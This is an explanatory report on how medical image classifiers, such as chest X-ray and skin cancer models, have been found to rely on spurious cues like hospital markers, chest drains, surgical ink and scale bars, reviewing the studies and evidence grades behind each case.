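# How often deployed AI systems are later found to rely on spurious cues

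## What does it mean for a deployed system to rely on a spurious cue?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Hospitals use classifiers to help read scans, phone apps use them to assess moles, and analysts use them to find vehicles in radar images. A classifier sometimes bases its answer on something other than the object of interest, such as a ruler beside the mole, a hospital's marker on the X-ray, or the ground around the vehicle. Each of these is a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not part of what the system should detect. A spurious cue that a trained model uses is called a *shortcut*.

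Relying on a spurious cue is also called Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the name to Hans, a horse that followed the facial expressions of whoever asked it questions and so seemed to understand human language. Hans could not answer when it could not see a face.

### Training and testing a classifier

Developers start with a large set of labelled images. They run the images through a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable settings called weights. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the labels. In a common design described in the glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), small filters slide over the image and respond to simple patterns such as edges, and further layers combine these into larger patterns. The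 final layer gives a weight to each feature from the earlier layers and adds them up into one output, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*.

The network is trained only on images and labels, so it can learn any feature that brings its outputs closer to the labels, even one unrelated to lungs or moles. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, networks tend to rely on a spurious cue when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the real signs.

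Developers then test the model on images that they held back. Glocker and colleagues split 127,118 scans from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, into 76,205 for training, 12,673 for choosing between versions of the model and 38,240 for testing, with no patient in more than one part. Their test is an *internal test*, because the test images come from the same sources as the training images. An *external test* uses images from a hospital, region or sensor that supplied no training data. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in only 173.

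Three numbers usually summarize a test of a model. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold for flagging, because a lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve) doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

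### A model that responds only to a marker

Suppose a hospital's technicians put a small marker on some X-rays, and in the training images the marker appears on 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives (these numbers are invented). Suppose also that the network has learned to detect only the marker. The marker appears at the same rates in the internal test images, so the network flags 80% of the positives and correctly does not flag 90% of the negatives.

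If one positive and one negative image are drawn at random, the probability that only the positive has a marker is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. In another 26% of draws, both images have a marker or neither does, and these ties count half. The model's AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. The chest X-ray models of Glocker and colleagues scored between 0.85 and 0.90, so this result would not look odd in a journal.

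| Where the model runs | Positives with marker | Negatives with marker | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 80% | 10% | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Clinic that marks every patient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Clinic that marks no one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Clinic with the opposite habit | 10% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 0.15 |

Suppose each clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. At the clinic that marks everyone, the model flags all 1,000, and staff would notice the 900 false alarms within a day. At the clinic that marks no one, it flags nobody and misses all 100 sick patients, yet 90% of its answers are right, which is one reason plain accuracy is a poor guide. The last row, where the link between cue and label reverses, is the worst case. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and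 Berens, 2026) illustrates the problem with a link that is positive in training and negative at test time.

The table leaves out a clinic that marks patients exactly as the training hospital did. The model keeps its 80% and 90% figures there as long as the clinic continues to mark patients that way, so counting right and wrong answers can't reveal that the model relies on the marker. If technicians add the marker because a doctor already suspects disease, the model repeats the doctor's suspicion as if it were a second opinion.

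Few real models are likely to rely on the cue alone. Müller and Berens found that reliance depended on how strongly the cue and label were correlated in the training data, so we should expect partial reliance. A model whose score rises with both the marker and signs of the disease itself would still flag the obvious cases at the clinic with no markers, but would miss the faint ones.

### Correlated, decodable, used

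People often run three different claims together here, and only the last of them describes a shortcut.

The weakest claim is that a cue correlates with the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* formalizes this by separating the input features that are relevant to the task from the rest, and calling any correlation between one of the remaining features and the label spurious. Its main example is a classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, but a landbird standing at a lake is still a landbird. This correlation exists in the world as well as in the dataset. Other correlations arise only from how someone collected the pictures, as when every waterbird photograph happens to carry a photographer's signature. Which features are spurious also depends on the task, since for a habitat classifier the water would be relevant and the bird spurious.

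So far, all of this concerns the data rather than any model. *MedQA-MM* (2026) is an *audit*, an investigation of what a model's outputs depend on, for models that answer questions about medical images. It counted 4,970 visible manual markups or overlays in a set of 13,940 images, and warns that such counts establish a risk in the dataset but not that any model relies on the marks. Likewise, the presence in a dataset of the ink that surgeons draw on skin around some moles does not show that a model relies on it.

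A cue can also be *decodable*, meaning that someone can recover it from the model's internal representation. The usual test is to freeze the trained network, replace its last layer and train the new one to predict the cue. If that works, the representation contains information about the cue, but the original last layer may give that information no weight. In the marker example, an engineer could find the marker perfectly decodable in a model whose diagnoses never change when the marker is added or removed.

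Glocker and colleagues showed that a positive result on this test does not prove that a network uses the cue. They trained a new last layer on a network that had learned to detect disease in chest X-rays, and it recovered patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. The same test gave 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 on a network with random weights. The photograph network had never processed a medical image, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. The researchers compare the test to a diagnostic with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

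Later work mostly repeats the warning that a model may encode an attribute without using it. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) makes this point after finding that age, race and sex can be recovered from disease models for several kinds of medical image. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) tries to test for use by checking whether unfairness between patient groups rises and falls with how strongly models encode the attribute. Even so, *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that current audit methods still measure reliance by whether a concept can be decoded. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also cites evidence that information can affect the output before it becomes easy to decode. If so, failing to decode a cue from one layer does not show that the model ignores it.

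A system relies on a spurious cue if changing the cue, and nothing else, changes its output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this with a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They started with images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the class associated with it. The score is the share of those images that the model switches to that class when the cue is added. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue tested. The marker-only model would score 1.

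### How far a system has got

This report uses five *deployment levels* to distinguish cases such as a shortcut in a student's project from one in a hospital's scanner software, even when the cue is identical.

1. **Research model.** A team built it for a study, and nobody uses it on real cases.
2. **Public model or benchmark.** Anyone can download the model, or the dataset on which others train and compare theirs.
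3. **Consumer app.** Members of the public can use it on their own pictures.
4. **Market-approved device.** The maker may lawfully sell it for a stated medical purpose, whether or not anyone has bought it.
5. **Device in routine use.** Staff rely on its outputs in ordinary work, outside a study.

Only the last three count as deployed. The fourth does not apply to satellite and radar systems, because medical device law does not cover them. A model that academics train to imitate a commercial product is still a research model, even if it closely matches the product.

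*Time to discovery* runs from the release of a system or dataset to the first public report of the cue. The *base rate* is the share of all deployed systems that rely on a shortcut, whether or not anyone has found it. It excludes research models, even famous ones.

The fourth level needs some explanation, because the two main forms of approval certify less than their names suggest. The European form is the CE mark. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer itself affixes the mark to indicate that the device meets the applicable requirements, including general standards of safety and performance and a clinical evaluation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the rules, explains that devices fall into four risk classes and that, depending on the class, the manufacturer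 must first bring in an independent assessor called a "notified body".

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices by one of three routes, which its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. The 510(k) route requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, with clinical data "as appropriate". De Novo classification is for low-to-moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent. Nearly all medical AI devices take the 510(k) route. They account for 1,376 of the 1,430 devices on the agency's list through 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a trade-press report on a study of that list.

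Neither a CE mark nor FDA clearance establishes which parts of an image a device's output depends on. Some devices can also be used without approval. Under certain conditions, the EU regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house from most of its requirements, so a hospital can use its own classifier daily without a CE mark.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that a particular model relies on a particular cue comes in three grades.

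**A subgroup or site difference** is weak evidence that a model relies on a spurious cue. When a model does worse at another hospital or on one group of patients, a cue is one possible explanation, but the second hospital may also have sicker patients or older machines. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that such a difference does not identify the cue. The difference can also come from the test set rather than the model. Glocker and colleagues found that their CheXpert model wrongly reported "no finding" more often for Black patients. When they resampled the test set to balance race, age and the frequency of disease, the gap seemed to disappear. A gap in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained, and they could not establish its cause.

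**An attribution map** is moderate evidence that a model relies on a spurious cue. The map, also called a heat map or saliency map, shows which pixels most influenced the output, so a bright patch over a hospital marker suggests that the model may be using the marker. Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by training models on hand X-rays after pasting a hospital's tag onto the images of all the children who had not reached puberty, so they knew what the right map would look like. The maps could pick out the tag if the investigator already suspected it and looked at images that contained it. They did poorly when the cue was a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a cue in models that did not depend on it. In a companion experiment, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier, and no explanation method helped those whom the researchers had not told about possible cues. Maps are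 even less useful when people can't see the cue, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes recent work in which networks exploited features that are not obvious to humans.

**A controlled change to the cue** gives strong evidence of whether a system relies on it. Hiding the questioner's face from Clever Hans was one such test. In a *paired-image test*, investigators compare the outputs for the same case with and without the cue, for instance by adding a marker digitally or by scanning one tissue slide on two machines. In a *masking test*, they remove the object or its background and measure the remaining accuracy. To produce a *counterfactual image*, software alters a picture until the model changes its answer, and people then inspect the alterations.

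These tests can go wrong too. A pasted marker may have sharp edges that no real marker has, and a counterfactual image may differ from the original in several ways at once. Investigators can learn about a finished model by giving it masked images. If they instead train a new model on images with the object blacked out and it still does well, they have shown that the background predicts the label in that dataset, but they still don't know what the original model used. Even a clean result applies only to the model tested, though it is a good reason to repeat the test on a company's product trained on other images.

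## Which hospital markers and treatment devices have X-ray systems relied on?

The best-documented shortcuts in radiology come from how staff took the X-ray or how they had already treated the patient. They include the hospital, the scanner, the metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and the tube that drains air from around a collapsed lung. Nearly all the evidence comes from research models and public models, and much of it is based on one network, CheXNet. Stanford researchers trained CheXNet to detect pneumonia and other chest conditions using ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. Other researchers then rebuilt CheXNet, or something close to it, to find out what its answers depended on.

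### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a pneumonia-detection network works at hospitals that supplied no training data. The models were built for research, on a simulated screening task. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of Indiana hospitals. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labelling software was also more likely to count a possible pneumonia as a positive case.

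| Training data | AUC, internal test | AUC, external tests |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

All five external scores are lower than the internal ones, though chance could explain two of the drops, both in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia.

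A network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on test images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It could have done better on the combined set by recognising the hospital, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, the AUC was 0.861.

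The joint network also had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so pooling the hospitals wasn't a mistake in itself. But if a hospital had bought the network because of its 0.931 score, it would have performed much worse than the hospital expected.

The team trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Another network separated portable scans from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained and used at one hospital can still pick up a cue of this kind. The researchers noticed how different the two departments' scans were only when they looked through the images themselves. The emergency department used another make of scanner,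 and the archive stored its images with black and white reversed.

An attribution map of the hospital-recognising network highlighted the metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark left or right. The token made the hospital trivial to identify, but the network could still have identified it with the token cropped out. The map divided each image into 49 squares, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

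None of this shows that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia in the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept pneumonia at 5% overall while changing each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC, external test (Indiana) |
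|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network scored equally well on internal and external tests. As the hospital became more predictive, the internal score rose and the external score fell. This is strong evidence that networks trained on such mixtures of hospital data use the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that they rely on the metal token is much weaker, because the map that highlighted the token came from the network that recognised hospitals, and nobody removed the token to see whether a pneumonia score would change.

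### COVID-19 and the side marker

Two years later, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested side markers directly in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks in the manner of six papers that had reported high accuracy. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, and developers used what they could find. The positive cases were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which a public repository had collected from journal figures and websites. The negative cases were the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images. Because all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from another, any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly, whether or not it had anything to do with lungs.

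Researchers tested the networks on two outside collections from the Valencia region of Spain, one with 1,596 positive X-rays and the other with 96,270 negative ones. The networks lost half their predictive performance on these images. Networks trained on the Spanish images did no better when tested on the original data. This surprised the researchers, because the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region and one research group had published both. But the positives came from many hospitals and the negatives from only one, and the two collections covered different years.

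DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this drop. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so model size did not explain it. Disease might also have been unusually obvious in the repository's images, which came mostly from publications, whereas the Spanish X-rays were labeled using laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

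Attribution maps highlighted the side markers, the arrows and other annotations from the journal figures, and the edges of the image. The team also trained software to make counterfactual images, turning negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. The software often added or removed side markers. It also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, a change radiologists would look for, so the networks had some real signs of disease available too.

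The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million and lowered its odds for the positive image by a factor of nearly 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These numbers come from individual images, so they can't be used to estimate how often a marker determined the result. They are still strong evidence that the networks used the markers.

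DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues carry over from one pair of collections to the other, so using them would raise a model's score on an external test. Patients' positioning differed between positives and negatives in both pairs, and networks could recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, at hospitals they had never trained on. The team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, a smaller share than one would infer from the external scores alone.

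Later work suggests that better-curated datasets can avoid at least the crudest cues. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 X-ray datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This finding is about the data, and those three datasets may still contain other cues.

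DeGrave told the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of these COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent" because doctors had laboratory tests for the disease and hospitals worry about liability. According to the school, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the published models, but it's unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. The team tested the marker swap on its own networks, so the result applies to COVID-Net only to the extent that COVID-Net resembles them.

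### Chest drains

A chest drain is a more dangerous cue than a side marker because, unlike the marker, it is related to disease. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let it out. On an X-ray the tube is easy to see, while the edge of the collapsed lung can be faint. A network that learns to detect the tube will do well on an archive full of treated patients, but in an emergency department it could miss a patient who has no drain because nobody has diagnosed the pneumothorax yet.

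Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a public copy of CheXNet detected pneumothorax better in patients with a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one, and 0.87 overall. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall score mostly measured performance on patients who had already been treated.

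This difference between subgroups is weak evidence on its own. Perhaps doctors put drains into patients with large pneumothoraces, and large ones are easier to detect. Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues addressed much of this objection in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*. They recorded pneumothorax size and any chest tubes in 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of them with a pneumothorax. They then ran CheXNet and a second algorithm, both trained on public data.

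The hardest comparison was between untreated patients, who had a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) but no chest tube, and patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. Neither algorithm could tell the two groups apart. In the easiest comparison, between patients with both a large pneumothorax and a tube and patients with neither, CheXNet's AUC rose to 0.875. A model that detected only collapsed lungs would have scored about the same regardless of which patients had tubes.

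Pneumothorax size does not explain the gap at this hospital well, because tubes were about equally common at every size. In a follow-up using 3,062 of the X-rays, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) reported tubes in 75% of one-sided pneumothoraces under 1 cm, 78% of those between 1 and 2 cm, and 72% of those over 2 cm. Some doubt remains about the controls, because a patient with a tube may still have a small pneumothorax that is not visible on the X-ray. I would be surprised if that accounted for a complete loss, but it could make the result look somewhat worse than it is.

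The follow-up also tried a remedy, in which annotators outlined the trapped air in the training X-rays so that the network learned to locate a pneumothorax as well as report it. Some of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment, and the algorithms were internal prototypes. The final one, "Algorithm 2", trained on 75,067 images, fewer than CheXNet's 112,120, but every positive case had an outline. It reached an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.726 for an earlier prototype in which 47% of the positive cases had outlines. The effect of tubes shrank but did not disappear. Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines, which probably helped, but Algorithm 2 also trained on images from more hospitals, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

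A more drastic remedy is to exclude all X-rays with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did this and reported AUCs above 0.94. The network then can't learn to rely on drains, but the test doesn't measure how it performs on patients who have one.

Newer models have trained on far more data than CheXNet, but they may still have the same problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a public model that had learned from chest X-rays and written reports together. They froze its image-reading part, attached 17 small classifiers at successive depths and trained these to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14. The last classifier scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

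| Model | Deployment level | AUC with drain | AUC without drain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of CheXNet | Public model | 0.94 | 0.77 | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
| Algorithm 1 (some outlines) | Research model | 0.767 | 0.601 | Rueckel and colleagues |
| Algorithm 2 (all outlines) | Research model | 0.892 | 0.831 | Rueckel and colleagues |
| MedCLIP with an added classifier | Public model | 0.840 | 0.812 | Pedersen and colleagues |

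The test sets differ, so the gap within each row is more informative than comparisons between rows. MedCLIP's gap is the smallest, but it is hard to interpret. Software supplied the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, they found drains in three that were labeled "no drain". Such errors make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

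The experiment also may not show whether MedCLIP itself relies on drains. The added classifiers learned from ChestX-ray14, where drains and pneumothorax go together, so they could have picked up the shortcut even if MedCLIP's own outputs ignore drains. The team also found that confidence in the positive cases jumped only in the last few layers, a pattern seen in earlier experiments with small artificial cues, such as a red square pasted onto the image. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also a small local feature, so it might produce the same pattern. A better reason for suspicion is earlier work cited by Pedersen and colleagues, in which MedCLIP and five related models, without any added classifier, did better on X-rays with drains. All of this is still weak evidence of a subgroup difference, and comparing each X-ray with a copy in which the drain has been digitally removed would be much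 more informative.

### Hip fractures, scanners and beer

Chest X-rays have had most of the attention, but models that read bone X-rays can rely on the same kinds of cues. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of them showing a fracture, from 9,024 patients. They trained research models to predict the fracture and 19 other things, from the patient's age to the technician on duty. All 20 predictions beat chance. The model of scanner was the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority was 0.79, about the same as for the fracture itself (0.78).

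An urgent order is a sign that somebody already suspects a fracture. To see how much the fracture network owed to such cues, the team built test sets in which the patients without fractures increasingly resembled the patients with them:

| How the two groups were alike | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Not matched | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

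The last test set still contained fractures, so a network that detected them should have kept an AUC well above 0.5. This network did not, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. Matching doesn't alter the images, so it can't identify which variable the network used, but the result is strong evidence that patient and hospital variables together accounted for most of the network's performance. The hospital variables alone, without the X-ray, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

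Networks don't have to rely on such cues, and the same test can also find no sign that a model does. When Badgeley and colleagues applied it to another research model, a hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues, the AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match on in that dataset, so the test could have missed a cue, but the contrast with the earlier result is large.

If a model's score partly reflects that an X-ray was ordered urgently, a doctor who considers both the score and the urgency counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as though the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss was modest in this simulation, but a doctor can't easily correct for it without knowing what the model uses.

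According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, researchers there trained models on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the models did so with "moderate accuracy". The researchers traced this accuracy to cues such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. When they tried to remove one cue, the models used another, and a model could even learn the year the X-ray was taken.

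The models that predicted bean and beer consumption from knee X-rays were research models that served as a warning, and no one would deploy them. A knee contains no direct trace of beer, so any success must come from indirect cues. Some of these cues might be in the knee itself, since age, sex and weight affect both joints and diets. If the target were plausible, such as early arthritis, the same success could easily be mistaken for a medical discovery.

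### Marketed products

None of these radiology cases involves a product confirmed to be in routine use. COVID-Net comes closest, but it is unclear what hospitals did with it. The lack of confirmed cases is not reassuring, because published tests of commercial X-ray tools seldom break down results by scanner, hospital or whether patients had a chest drain.

*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1.2 of Annalise CXR, a commercial system from Sydney that reports up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray, on 2,557 cases from Australia and the United States. The AUC was 0.981 for a simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for a tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind in which trapped air pushes the organs of the chest to one side. Neither figure fell by a meaningful amount among patients without a chest drain, the tube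 used to treat a pneumothorax. The team had defined a meaningful fall in advance as more than 0.05.

Seah and colleagues think the network probably learned to distinguish drains from pneumothoraces because the developers had labelled drains as a separate finding in the training data. The training labels covered three of the four subgroups the study tested, and performance dropped most in the fourth, patients who were not upright. Seah and colleagues also point out that a pneumothorax is harder to see in a patient lying down, so this result only suggests that the labels helped.

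This is good evidence against a heavy dependence on drains, but it has limits. Seah worked for the manufacturer, though Oakden-Rayner was among the co-authors. The test was internal, and only 65 simple pneumothoraces had no drain. The study also compared drain-free patients only with one another. It did not compare untreated patients with controls who had tubes, which was the comparison on which CheXNet failed.

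Independent comparisons cover more products but measure their accuracy, not their reliance on particular cues. In 2023 a Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested four commercial tools on X-rays from 2,040 patients. The tools were Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgencies, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. AUCs for pneumothorax ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. The tools missed small pneumothoraces more often than large ones. They also raised more false alarms than radiologists did, especially for cloudy areas of lung in patients with several findings at once. Plesner concluded in a 2023 release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that AI should not make diagnoses autonomously.

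The team broke its results down by the severity and number of findings and by the direction of the X-ray beam, but none of these breakdowns separates patients with drains from those without. A patient with four findings is more likely to have tubes and wires in the image, but also has a chest that is harder to read, so the extra false alarms are equally consistent with reliance on those devices and with ordinary error.

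Carey (2025), in *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, previewed a later British comparison of nine AI tools on 394 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 93.9% and sensitivity from 54.3% to 92.5%, so the least sensitive tool missed nearly half the pneumothoraces. A tool that depends on chest drains would be expected to miss untreated cases first, but the preview doesn't report results separately for patients with and without drains.

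AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* (May 2026) describes a larger study in which Ahmed Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial devices on the same 5,235 X-rays from one UK centre. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, and the devices produced between 10 and 2,039 more false positives than radiologists' reports. Manufacturers setting different thresholds could explain some of that spread, but the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, still ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

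The devices' answers also showed little agreement with one another, so the devices must have learned different things. Possible reasons include spurious cues, the amount of training data and the quality of its labels. An editorial published with the study asked researchers to analyse why such differences occur.

A hospital could at least test a product for reliance on chest drains without access to its code or training data. It would need X-rays of untreated pneumothoraces and of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. Rueckel and colleagues' follow-up study had 170 of the first kind and 293 of the second, all from a single hospital.

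## Which rulers, ink marks and scale bars have misled skin cancer systems?

The X-ray evidence came almost entirely from research models. For skin cancer, investigators have run controlled tests on a product already approved for sale in Europe, Moleanalyzer-pro, made by the German company FotoFinder Systems. It estimates the probability that a mole is a melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. It works on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that also shows the deeper layers of the skin.

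### Surgical ink

Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink changes a commercial neural network's answers. They gave the network three versions of each image of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas: one without ink, one with ink, and one cropped to remove the ink.

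| Images | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 84.1% | 22 | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 58 | 45.8% | 23 | 100% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 | 97.2% | 23 | 100% | 0.993 |

The marked and unmarked sets show the same lesions, so the 41 extra false alarms can't come from one set having harder cases. The team added ink to the melanoma images digitally and checked that it matched real ink. Any flaw in the digital ink would not affect the fall in specificity, which depends only on the benign moles.

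The AUC fell much less than the specificity did. The AUC measures only how the network ranks lesions, so it would not have changed if ink had raised every score by the same amount. Most of the damage therefore came from scores rising past a fixed threshold. A clinic that inked every mole could undo much of it by raising the threshold, but this would not work if the clinic inked only some moles, because an inked benign mole might then score higher than a melanoma without ink.

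Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink, since the cropped images produced 14 fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones. Something else in the surrounding skin may have been raising the scores, or the network may do better when the mole fills more of the picture. Cropping changes both, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network reacted to ink because markings may have been more common on the melanomas in its training images. That would make the ink a true shortcut, but this explanation is an inference from the network's behaviour. The paired test shows that ink changes the output, but it can't show how the network learned to respond to it.

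Another possibility is that the network misclassified ink as a real sign of disease. Dermatologists regard a blue-white veil over a lesion as a specific sign of melanoma, and the study's heat maps linked the false alarms to the blue markings. A network that had learned to associate blue with melanoma might flag inked moles even if few of its training images contained ink. The ink would then cause errors without being a shortcut, because a shortcut has to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Counting the inked melanomas and inked moles among the more than 120,000 training images would help settle the question.

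A false alarm can lead a doctor to remove a harmless mole, and the moles most likely to have ink on them are those a doctor already suspects. The researchers advise keeping ink out of any image the network will analyze.

### Scale bars

Dermoscopic images often include a scale bar, a row of ruled marks that shows the size of the lesion. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro again in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added each of six scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, which made 910 images including the plain controls. The network had by then been trained on more than 150,000 images, so it may have been a newer version than the one in the ink study.

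Without a scale bar, the network wrongly flagged 13 of 107 benign moles, a specificity of 87.9%. With four of the six scale bars, it wrongly flagged between 60 and all 107, and specificity fell to between 43.9% and 0%.

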